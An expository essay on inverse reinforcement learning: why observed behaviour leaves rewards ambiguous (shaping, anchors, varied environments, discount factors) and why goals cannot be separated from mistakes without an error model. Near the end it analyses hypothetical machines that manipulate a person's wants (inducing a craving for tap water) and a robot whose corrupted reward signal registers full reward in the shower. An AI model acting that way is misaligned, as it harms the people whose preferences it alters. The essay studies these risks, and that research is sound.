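*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*).

An observer who watches for long enough can work out π and *T* by counting, and Cao and colleagues assume that the observer also knows γ and λ. Only *V* is missing. Their theorem shows that replacing *V* in the formula with any number *v*(*s*) for each state yields a reward that fits the policy exactly.

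We need to prove that a person with this reward would value the states at *v*. Suppose they valued some states above *v*. By the formula, the excess in each state is γ times a kind of average of the excesses in the states that may come next. The largest excess could then be no bigger than γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number when γ is below 1. The same reasoning rules out a shortfall.

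Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state. With 100 states and five actions, the observer has 400 numbers to determine 500 unknowns. More observation makes the estimates of those 400 numbers more precise but does not add to them.

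The terms containing *v* are the refunds and deposits of potential shaping. Kang restates a result that the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002, which is that two rewards lead to the same noisily rational policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Shaping is therefore the only source of ambiguity in this setting. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this to infinitely many states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, so the ambiguity is not limited to small examples.

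Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how quickly a learner can find the part of the reward that behaviour reveals. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut it to about a tenth. Their measure of error excludes differences between rewards that never show up in behaviour, so the error can become very small without any progress in identifying the full reward.

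### A flat and a cottage

The smallest example has two states and two actions. State A is a flat in town and state B is a cottage by the sea. Each morning the person either stays or switches to the other place, and in both states each action has probability 0.5. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5. The logarithm of each action's probability is −0.693, so each reward is −0.693 plus whatever the refunds and deposits contribute. The table uses three values for *v*(B), with *v*(A) set at 0.

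| Action | *v*(B) = 0 | *v*(B) = 4 | *v*(B) = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Switch from A to B | −0.693 | −2.693 | 1.307 |
| Stay in B | −0.693 | 1.307 | −2.693 |
| Switch from B to A | −0.693 | 3.307 | −4.693 |

The minus signs don't matter, because adding the same number to every reward makes no difference. The first column describes someone who is completely indifferent. The person in the second loves the cottage, hates the drive there and enjoys the trip home even more than a day by the sea. The person in the third enjoys the drive there but finds the cottage dismal and the trip home worse.

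All three people would choose each option half the time. In the second column, staying in the flat is worth −0.693 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.693, and driving to the cottage is worth −2.693 + 0.5 × 4 = −0.693. At the cottage, staying is worth 1.307 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.307, and leaving is worth 3.307 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.307. The two options have equal value in each place, so the person is equally likely to take either. Adding the surplus of 0.693 to the value of the options gives 0 for the flat and 4 for the cottage, as assumed.

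With two states, we can choose two numbers freely, *v*(A) and *v*(B). Raising both by the same amount is harmless because it only adds a constant to every reward. But the difference between *v*(B) and *v*(A) is also free, and it determines whether this person likes the seaside.

The simplest choice is to set *v* to 0 everywhere. The reward is then λ log π, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the "myopic" reward. A person with this reward does each thing for its own sake and never for what comes later. If someone keeps 95 per cent of their dental appointments, this reward implies that they enjoy an hour of drilling nearly three units more than an hour at home. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that people are myopic in this way.

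### Where the ambiguity is harmless

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed the behavioural models in common use, including noisy rationality. They found that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but may not be in a new environment.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states the reassuring half of this exactly. If the transition rule and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits a noisily rational person gives the same difference in value between any two policies from any starting state. In all three columns, for instance, staying in the flat for ever is worth −1.386. So is driving to the cottage and staying there for ever, because the pleasure or misery of the cottage exactly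 offsets that of the drive.

A machine can therefore choose better than the person it learns from. If someone takes the better of two routes to work only 73 per cent of the time, a machine that treats the other trips as mistakes can take the better one every time, without determining whether the person prefers it for the scenery or the early arrival. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method, in which a team at Google learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. People follow those recommendations largely on the same roads where Google learned the preferences.

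Now suppose a machine can drive the person from the flat to the cottage overnight, while they sleep. One such lift is worth nothing to the person in the first column. In the second column it is worth 2 units, because waking up at the cottage is worth 4 units more than waking up at the flat, and tomorrow's value is discounted by half. In the third column it is worth −2. Years of coin-tossing fit all three columns equally well, so they can't show whether the person would be grateful for the lift.

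The trouble comes from how a reward function records the deposits. In the second column, the −2.693 for driving to the cottage includes a charge of 2 that offsets the value of getting there. The lift gets the person there without driving, so it avoids the charge. Skalse and Abate use a more general kind of reward, which can also depend on the state an action leads to. The charge could then apply to arriving at the cottage by any means, which would make the lift worth nothing. But in the old environment everyone who arrives at the cottage has driven there, so the data don't show whether the charge applies to the drive or to the arrival.

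Some changes to the environment still lead to the same prediction under every reward that fits. Suppose a new toll on the road to the cottage lowers the reward for taking it by 1 unit in every column, without changing where the road leads. The three rewards still differ only by shaping, so they all predict that the person now stays in the flat on about 69 per cent of the mornings they wake up there. Rawat and Rust cite several results of this kind.

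For Russell's proposal, however, lifts matter more than tolls. A capable machine is useful largely because it can do things that people could not do for themselves, and each one changes where actions lead. The machine would need to know why people put up with the drive, which it could safely ignore if it only planned their week.

### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists face the same problem because governments ask them about policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little record of how Danes behave when the tax is lower. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. The study found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue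 and reduce emissions. Such studies have to fill the gaps in the reward, usually by assuming that it has a particular mathematical form or by fixing some of the rewards in advance.

The standard way to do the second is to choose one action in each state, the *anchor action*, and treat its reward as known. With *n* states, this supplies the *n* missing numbers. Suppose the person in the example is the one who loves the cottage, and the observer knows that staying is worth −0.693 at the flat and 1.307 at the cottage. The value of staying at the cottage is then 1.307 + 0.5 × *V*(B). It must also equal *V*(B) − 0.693, because the person stays half the time, so *V*(B) is 4. The same calculation for the flat gives *V*(A) = 0, and the formula then yields the two rewards for switching. Kang proves that these steps always lead to exactly one answer.

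If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the data. An observer who assumes that staying is worth 0 in both places will calculate that *V* is 1.386 in both and that all four rewards are 0. These rewards fit the coin-tossing perfectly, but they wrongly imply that someone who loves the cottage doesn't care where they are.

Specialists disagree about how serious this is. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", on the grounds that it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can spoil predictions about new circumstances. Kang's description is fair in the old environment, where any anchor allows a perfect fit and leaves comparisons between policies unchanged. But an anchor fixes a number in every state, whereas choosing a zero point would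 fix only one. In the example, assuming that staying is worth the same in both places settles the question the observer was trying to answer. Rawat and Rust's warning therefore seems the better guide for anyone who wants to know what the person likes.

An anchor is most convincing when something outside the behaviour supports it. Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines uses replacement as the anchor and takes the cost of a new engine as given. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, is about people who buy serial fiction one episode at a time. Its anchor is giving up on the series, which the study assumes is worth nothing from then on. That is plausible for a reader with plenty of other things to read, but less so for one who keeps wondering how the story ends.

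*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also allows other kinds of anchor. For example, the observer can assume a value for the average reward of all the actions in each state, or estimate it from separate data. In medicine, that data could be records of how patients fared under standard care. The observer would then be measuring the average instead of guessing it, provided the recorded outcome is what the patients or their doctors wanted.

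It is hard to think of an anchor that would work for a whole life. The usual candidate is doing nothing, but most people value an hour of doing nothing on a beach more than an hour of it in a dentist's waiting room. To use it as an anchor, an observer would need to know how much its value differs between all the situations in the human record, which is already much of what the observer hoped to learn from that record.

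Computer scientists have tried to avoid anchors by restricting what a reward can depend on. In *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, a program learns a reward and a potential separately, in the hope that the reward will still be correct when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust report a success with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a version trained to imitate earlier behaviour failed completely, while one that used the separately learned reward learned a new way to crawl.

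Kang shows that the separation is reliable only under four conditions. The reward must depend on the state alone, the outcome of every action must be certain, the states must be suitably connected, and the training must reach an exact equilibrium. If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns. The first condition suits an ant that only has to get somewhere, but it rules out enjoying or hating a drive. Applied to the flat and the cottage, it makes staying and switching equally rewarding in each place, which is possible only if *v*(A) and *v*(B) are equal. An observer using the method would therefore conclude that the person was indifferent, whatever they felt about the sea. Observers who can't defend such an assumption have to see how the same person behaves when the actions lead somewhere else.

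## When varied situations fix the reward

Suppose a landslide closes the road between the flat and the cottage, and a diversion brings every driver back to where they started. The person can still set off each morning, and the drive is as pleasant or unpleasant as before, but they wake up in the same place whatever they do. When the road was open, someone who was indifferent, someone who loved the cottage and someone who found it dismal all behaved as if they were tossing a coin, but with the diversion in place they behave differently.

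Setting off no longer affects the future, so the choice depends only on the immediate rewards. For the person who loves the cottage, the reward at the flat is −0.693 for staying and −2.693 for setting off. Staying is better by 2 units, so under noisy rationality this person stays with probability *e*²/(1 + *e*²), or 88 per cent. At the cottage, the reward is 3.307 for setting off and 1.307 for staying, so this person sets off on 88 per cent of mornings, for the drive alone. The person who finds the cottage dismal does the opposite in both places, and the indifferent person still chooses each option half the time.

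An observer can now work out the missing number, *v*(B) − *v*(A). Behaviour on the open road implies that staying at the flat is worth 0.5 × (*v*(B) − *v*(A)) more than driving away. Behaviour on the loop shows the size of that advantage, which equals the logarithm of the odds of staying. For someone who stays 88 per cent of the time, that logarithm is 2, so *v*(B) − *v*(A) must be 4. This determines all four rewards, apart from the same constant added to each.

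The observer can estimate the same difference a second time from mornings at the cottage. If the two estimates disagreed, no reward could explain the person's behaviour on both roads, and the observer would know that one of the assumptions was wrong.

The evidence also builds up quickly. Someone who loves the cottage is 39 times as likely as someone who is indifferent to stay at the flat on nine of the first ten mornings there after the landslide. The observer can also tell that the person would be grateful for an overnight lift to the cottage once the road reopens.

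### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two noisily rational people who have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition rules. If the two environments are *value-distinguishing*, at most one reward function, up to a constant, fits both people's behaviour.

The deposits and refunds that behaviour fails to reveal depend on where actions lead, so changing the transition rule changes which ones stay hidden. Two environments are value-distinguishing if adding the same number to every reward is the only reward change that goes undetected in both.

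Environments can look very different and still fail this condition. One example is the loop paired with a world in which a night train carries the person to their other home every night, whatever they did during the day. The person cannot choose where they wake up in either world. If we add 3 units of reward to everything they do at the cottage, their choices stay the same, because nothing they do affects whether they collect the extra units. Watching them in these two worlds would show how they feel about driving, but not whether they prefer the cottage to the flat. The open road helps show this, because there the person can accept a bad drive to get a good day.

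Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test a computer can run. Each action in each state gives one equation linking the states' values in one environment to their values in the other. The test counts the independent equations, and this count is called the *rank*. With *n* states there are 2*n* unknown values, and the data identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1. The flat and the cottage are two states, so the rank must be 3. The open road and the loop together give a rank of 3, but the loop and the night train give only 2.

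The test extends to any number of people, and it isn't hard to pass if the environments are unrelated. Rolland and colleagues tried it on randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 attempts reached the required rank of 35. People's real environments have much more in common than these random ones.

### Designing the experiments

An observer who can design the environments needs very few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who never makes mistakes and whose reward depends only on where they are. The observer can choose any transition rule, and begins by finding the best place with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up all the places and lets the person, in each one, either stay or move to its partner. A single experiment compares every pair at once, so each round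 eliminates half the remaining candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst place.

In each remaining place, the learner then offers the person a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best place and the worst. Each answer halves the range in which that place's value can lie. An observer could measure coffee against tea and cocoa in the same way. With 1,024 places, ten experiments find the best and ten more find the worst. Another seven measure all the places in between to within 1 per cent of the distance from worst to best. Doubling the number of places adds only two experiments.

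The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of places, though each experiment has to reveal what the person would do in all 1,024. Amin and Singh call it "unrealistic to imagine that the learner can arbitrarily influence the environment", so they studied a weaker learner that can only put up walls in a maze. If someone always heads for one square, the learner can't tell whether they also like another square on the way. But if walls put the first square 11 steps away and the second only four, and the person now goes to the second, the learner finds out that they like it and roughly how much. In simulated mazes where the best square was worth 10, even the best method confined to a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

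*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to noisily rational behaviour. The method picks each new environment by how much it would add to what the learner already knows. With 100 random mazes to choose from, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes with every goal walled off. In these mazes, a simulated person wanders about evenly, which shows that they have no preference among the squares that aren't goals.

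Villin and colleagues also had a learner infer a reward from 100 demonstrations in a single environment, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It did worse than a program that copied the demonstrated behaviour. When the demonstrations instead came from environments the learner chose from a varied set, its worst loss fell to about a sixth of what it had been. The usual argument for inferring rewards is that they carry over to new circumstances better than habits do. That advantage seems to depend on having seen the person in more than one kind of circumstance.

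### Environments that differ too little

A pair of environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two places, one that the person likes and one that gives them nothing. In one environment, they have a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the unrewarding place whatever they do. In the other, the chance is 25 per cent, except that one action in one place raises it slightly. The pair passes because of that exception, however slight the rise, and would otherwise fail for the same reason as the loop and the night train. But the opposite reward, under which the person dislikes the place they really like, fits the behaviour almost as well as the true one, and a machine that acted on it in a third environment would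 do badly.

This is because the rewards that fit each of two environments can be pictured as a line, with the true reward where the two lines cross. A small error in either line can move the crossing a long way if the lines are nearly parallel, but hardly moves it if they meet at a right angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this angle for environments of any size and use it to set an upper limit on how badly a learned reward can do in other environments. When the angle is small, halving it makes the limit four times as loose. The limit can also grow exponentially with how far ahead the person looks, but it describes the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

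In the experiments, two simulated people crossed a grid with the same goals, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. When the winds were light, the two environments were almost the same, and the learned reward carried over poorly to a grid with a south wind. It carried over better as the winds grew stronger. The same analysis also shows that a reward learned in one environment works approximately in any other that is close enough to it. A machine that moved with someone from one English town to the next would probably not need to learn their preferences again.

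### Impatience and deadlines

People in the same environment can also supply the missing information if they differ in how much they care about the future. Someone with a discount factor of 0 considers only immediate rewards. If this person shares the cottage lover's tastes, they stay at the flat on 88 per cent of mornings even though the road is open. An observer who watched both people would learn as much as they did from the landslide. On a simulated grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward by varying only the discount factor.

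However, the observer has to know both discount factors, and Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that these are unknown in most applications. They give the example of intensive care doctors, who may all want the same thing for their patients but differ in how soon they try to take them off a ventilator. They prove that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factors will find either no reward that fits the behaviour or exactly one, which may be false.

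In the example of the flat and the cottage, suppose the observer correctly assumes that the impatient person has a discount factor of 0, but assumes that the patient person's is 0.25 when it is really 0.5. One reward still fits both people's behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from what they do. That reward makes a day at the cottage worth 6 units more than a day at the flat, when the true difference is 2.

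Observing more people can help. In experiments with more than two people, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors left any reward that fitted everyone, so the data often identified both the reward and the discount factors. Rawat and Rust report in their survey that watching people with different horizons identifies both, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Watching several less capable people alongside an expert can also greatly reduce the number of rewards that fit, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024).

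A deadline can help identify the reward from one person's behaviour, much as observing a second person with a different discount factor would. On the last morning before both leases run out, the cottage lover has no future in either place to think about, so their choice again depends only on the immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a fixed number of steps can identify the reward within a single environment, as long as the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches and the observer knows what each final state is worth. The person must also be able to reach every state, and their actions must lead to sufficiently different mixtures of states. People face many deadlines, such as the end of a holiday or the last month in a job. But the observer needs to see many such endings, and most still leave a person with future consequences to consider, such as whether a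 former employer will give them a reference.

### What people cannot influence

Some preferences stay hidden however many people the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous variable*, meaning a part of the state, such as the weather, that changes over time independently of what the person does and of the rest of the state. Suppose we add 5 units of reward to everything the person does on sunny days. They receive the 5 units whichever action they choose, so their behaviour stays the same. This is true in every climate, so watching more people or more kinds of weather would not show whether they enjoy sunshine for its own sake.

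Choices that depend on the weather can still reveal preferences. If someone drives to the cottage only on sunny days, an observer can infer that sunshine makes the drive or the cottage better compared with staying at home. Once people can move to a sunnier town, their choices partly determine how much sunshine they get, so the result no longer applies. It still applies to anything nobody has ever been able to influence, such as the fact that everyone dies and, until recently, most of the course of ageing.

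A machine may not need to know preferences of this kind. Rolland and colleagues also work out when every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the right behaviour in a new one. This happens exactly when watching the person in the new environment would not rule out any more rewards. In one example, simulated people cross a grid where the wind blows them about. Observing four people, each facing a different pattern of winds, did not identify the reward, and adding more people didn't help. But the rewards that fitted those four people's behaviour were good enough to plan a route under any other pattern of winds.

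Rolland and colleagues found the same in a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. Two versions of the model, with different amounts of fluctuation, gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. The results still predicted what the firm would do when its productivity fluctuated at least fifteen times as much. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, capital and investment, the same two versions identified it exactly.

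This is reassuring about machines that cannot change the weather. But a machine that could seed clouds would make the weather depend on someone's actions for the first time, and the old data would not show whether people wanted that.

### What the theorems take for granted

All these results assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. In the example, the drive has to be exactly as pleasant on the loop as it was on the open road. But a real driver might well find a road more tedious when it leads nowhere. They would then stay at home more often, and an observer would overestimate how much they had disliked driving to the cottage. Comparing different people requires assuming that they all want the same things to the same degree.

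The observer must also know where actions lead and assume that the person knows too. A driver who hasn't heard about the diversion will still toss a coin on the first morning after the landslide. If the observer assumes the driver has heard, the coin toss looks like evidence of indifference.

Finally, the theorems assume a behavioural model, usually noisy rationality, and that the observer has seen enough to estimate what the person does in every state they can reach. Some results still hold under small departures from these assumptions. Rolland and colleagues calculate how large an error in the transition rule their test can tolerate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their guarantees still hold if people fall somewhat short of the assumed model, with an extra error that depends on the size of the shortfall, and Villin and colleagues prove something similar. But Rolland and colleagues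 acknowledge that humans "do not follow this idealized mathematical model". They prove the same results for a wider class of models, but leave open whether any of those describes people better.

### History as a set of experiments

History has put people in a great many environments. Strikes, floods, new bridges and new laws all change the results of people's actions, usually without anyone intending to study the effects. If a commuter's office closes for a month and they still take the 7.40 train, they enjoy the ride. Rolland and colleagues note that observing one person whose environment changes over time would work as well as observing two people with the same tastes in different environments, provided that the person adapts to the changes and their reward stays the same.

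The landslide was informative because it happened to the person whatever their tastes. Most of the variety in the record arose differently, because people largely choose their situations, partly according to what they want. The people who live in a city and those who have left it for the coast, for example, probably never shared a reward function. An observer who assumes that they did may find no reward function that fits both groups, or may infer one that neither group has.

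Changes imposed from outside are hard to learn from because they usually alter several things at once. An epidemic that closes the office also empties the trains and makes passengers nervous about each other, so a commuter who stays at home may have loved the ride as it used to be. To infer preferences from such an event, an observer has to decide which parts of the experience it changed, and behaviour during the epidemic won't settle that.

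The record also contains billions of ordinary journeys to work but comparatively few landslides, and another billion such journeys would add little. The learner that Villin and colleagues designed could select the most informative maze, but a machine learning from history is limited to the situations that occurred. Rawat and Rust call it a "luxury" to be able to run experiments that show how people's behaviour changes between environments.

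The most serious difficulty concerns situations that have never arisen. Villin and colleagues prove that a learner's possible error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect choices in the old ones, so more observation in the old ones can't reduce it. Nobody has yet had to choose between living to 80 and living to 800, or between continuing to grieve and having a machine remove the grief. Characters in novels have faced such choices, but novelists decided what they chose. Russell's proposal is meant for machines that could one day make such options real, so the second part of the error could be large in the decisions where the machine's advice matters most.

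How much familiar situations reveal about preferences in unfamiliar ones depends on how far the unfamiliar ones are made of familiar things. A life of 800 years would include friendship, illness, boredom and work, which people have traded off against each other throughout recorded history. If the reward is a weighted sum of such features, the observer only needs to have seen the features vary independently, not in every combination. In the method of Villin and colleagues, the number of demonstrations needed after an initial warm-up depends on how many independent features the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. This is probably the best hope for inferring preferences from the human record, but it requires the right list of features, and those features must keep adding up in the same way far outside ordinary experience. Someone who would gladly accept a little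 boredom for another year of life at 80 might not do so at 700.

A machine that deals with people directly can also create some of the missing variety. If it doesn't know whether someone would like to wake up at the cottage, it can offer to drive them there one night and see whether they ask to go again. It might learn more from that one trip than from years of watching them come and go by themselves. This approach suits offers that a person can turn down the following evening. It is much less useful for removing a grief, because the person judging the result would no longer be the one who had the grief.

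## Why unlimited data cannot separate goals from mistakes

Every method described so far needs someone to supply a behavioural model. The fourth premise of the case for the human record is that the observer has such a model or can learn one. Paul Christiano removes every other obstacle in what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must use them to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

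The problem is easy in the sense that the data have no gaps. The table has a row for every road the person might drive on, and one for the choice between living to 80 and living to 800. It also lists what the person would answer if a friend, a judge or a machine asked what they wanted. Even so, Christiano thinks the problem is wide open and that researchers have made very little headway on it. He thinks inferring the person's goals would be very hard even if they were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

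### What a perfect prediction leaves out

Suppose a café offers a diner cake or fruit at the end of every lunch, and the diner always takes cake. A machine that knows what the diner would choose in every situation can order exactly as the diner would. To order better than the diner, it has to know whether the diner wants the cake or keeps choosing it by mistake. Better prediction can't help, because the prediction is already perfect and leads only to what Christiano calls "human mimicry and no farther".

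To improve on a person's decisions, a machine needs a model of their mistakes, which determines which parts of their behaviour to discard. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". But programmers can't train this model in the usual way, by checking its predictions against what the person does. If someone eats cake, a model that treats this as a goal and a model that treats it as a lapse both predict it, so they get the same score.

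Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people come close to choosing well. He doubts that they would work for designing a city, running a company or setting public policy. Most existing models treat mistakes as random noise, but human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be "reproductive success", which would not help a machine with an everyday task such as ordering lunch. Christiano thinks cognitive science might one day give a better answer, but is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

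### A theorem about wants and behavioural models

The problem got a mathematical form from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a behavioural model *p*, so the person's policy π is

*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and the environment completely and has to work out *p* and *R*. The policy gives a single action in each state. But a state can include everything that has happened so far, so the set-up also covers people who learn, change their minds or appear to act at random.

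Their first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy π, some behavioural model maps the reward function to π. One such model ignores the reward function and always returns π, which proves the theorem. So even complete knowledge of what a person would do rules out no reward function. It also rules out few behavioural models, since every model that produces π for at least one reward function remains possible.

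We can check this by counting. Suppose the diner either loves cake, hates it or doesn't care. A behavioural model specifies whether the diner would take cake or fruit in each of these cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models. With three possible rewards, there are 24 pairs of model and reward. When the diner takes cake, the observer can eliminate half of them, but the 12 that remain include four for each reward. If the observer started by treating all the pairs as equally likely, each reward still has a one-in-three chance. With more states and more rewards the numbers grow, but every reward still has an equal share of the remaining pairs.

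A Bayesian observer needs to know how probable the behaviour would be if the person had a particular reward function. That probability is an average over behavioural models, weighted by each model's prior probability, which the observer can't learn from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption. The comparison is apt only if there is no other way to find out what a person wants, as a fact about them.

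### Three diners who all take cake

Three very different people would order the same lunch.

| Diner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Behavioural model | Best order for this diner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| Hates cake and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lower reward | Fruit |
| Wants nothing and acts by reflex | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards | Either |

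Armstrong and Mindermann construct all three explanations for an entire life, each as a pair of a reward function and a behavioural model, and call these pairs *degenerate*. The diner who chooses well is rewarded only for behaving as they already do, and has a *greedy* model, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The perverse diner has the negative of that reward function and a model that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reflex diner has a reward of zero everywhere and a behavioural model that contains the policy.

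The greedy pair's explanation of a single choice, that the diner loves cake, is also the obvious one. The pair looks odd only when there is more behaviour to explain. Suppose the diner promises a doctor every January to give up cake, eats it behind a newspaper in February, and once bites their tongue while hurrying to finish. Most people would conclude that the diner likes sugar, wants to be healthy and has limited willpower. Under the greedy pair, the diner wanted to make the promise, break it, hide behind the newspaper and bite their tongue. No behaviour could count against this explanation. The noisy version is the myopic reward, which Rawat and Rust call a "trivial" estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly.

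The sensible account of the diner also has a mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the behavioural model that does with any reward what *p* would do with the opposite reward. The two minus signs cancel, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. The mirrored diner dislikes sugar and wants to be ill, but acts as an ordinary, fallible person with the opposite preferences would. This diner makes the same promises to the doctor and, when asked, gives the same sincere-sounding account of wanting to be healthy.

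Varied environments don't help here, although they resolved the ambiguity between the flat and the cottage. On the looped road, an observer who assumed noisy rationality concluded that staying at the flat was 2 units better for the cottage lover than setting off. An observer who assumed that people favour *worse* options by the same formula would conclude that it was 2 units worse. Both would predict the person's behaviour correctly on every other road. Amin and Singh's experiments could identify the reward of someone who never makes mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even an unlimited number of environments may not be enough when the observer doesn't know how the person errs.

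The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. A reader's comment on Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every morning. A machine might infer that this person would rather not drink it, and does so only because they can't wake up otherwise. But the person also never takes heroin, and if they tried it they would behave as though they wanted more. A machine could just as well infer that they want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it. Each inference relies on a different theory of human irrationality, but both theories predict the same behaviour.

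### How much a machine could lose

The harm from getting this wrong is usually measured as *regret*, the difference in value to the person between the best possible choices and the machine's choices. Suppose the machine orders ten lunches. A cake lover gains 1 from each cake and 0 from each fruit, and a cake hater the reverse. If the machine orders seven cakes and three fruits, its regret is 3 for the cake lover and 7 for the cake hater. Whatever it orders, the two regrets add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5. The worst possible regret is 10, which results from ordering only fruit for a cake lover, for example. The lowest regret the machine can guarantee is therefore half of the worst case, which it achieves by ordering five of each.

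*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, proves the general result. It covers robots whose reward signal can be faulty, such as a domestic robot that registers full reward whenever it stands in the shower. If any reward function and any fault are possible, the robot can't tell whether standing in the shower is really that good or the signal is wrong. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, as in the example of the ten lunches, and shows that every strategy has at least half the maximum regret under some possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to a machine that learns from people, with the unknown behavioural model in place of the faulty signal.

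The bound describes a worst case, regardless of how likely it is. A machine that assigned a one-in-a-million probability to the person hating cake would order cake every day and expect to lose almost nothing. But it would need a reason to assign that probability. Everitt and colleagues call their result "not surprising", since a signal that may be wrong in any way carries no information. They take it as a reason to specify exactly how signals can go wrong.

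A wrong division between goals and mistakes can also hide the machine's own influence. A complete table includes what the diner would do after a manipulative advertisement, an injection or brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least two accounts fit this behaviour. Either the diner is rational throughout and has different wants after the operation, or the diner's wants are unchanged and the surgeon has overridden them. A machine that accepted the first account could count it as a success to make the diner crave tap water, which is cheap to supply. It might cause that craving even if it thought the account improbable, provided the reward was large enough.

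### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most people would dismiss the perverse diner as contrived, and scientists often reject contrived theories using Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. The standard mathematical version measures an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. An observer can build this preference for simplicity into a prior by halving an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program.

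*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why it matters more here than in physics when two theories make the same predictions. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where general relativity predicts it will go. But an engineer can use either theory, because satellite navigation works equally well with both. When two accounts of a person's goals and mistakes predict the same behaviour, however, a machine that acts on one may do the opposite of a machine that acts on the other. This difference counts against Russell's claim that human values are no harder to learn than the rest of the world.

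Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour has a program *L* bits long. Applying the pair's model to its reward gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a behavioural model that ignores its input, and a few more attach a reward of zero. If no such conversion adds more than *c* bits, the reflex pair has a program of at most *L* + *c* bits. Similar conversions produce the greedy and perverse pairs. Changing two signs turns any pair into its mirror image, so the programs for the sensible account and its mirror image differ in length by at most *c* bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if *c* is small.

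The proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, and the sensible account could be closer still. Small differences in length matter a great deal if each extra bit halves the probability. An explanation ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely, and one twenty bits longer is about a million times less likely. Simplicity could therefore still favour the sensible account by a wide margin, even if the degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the minimum.

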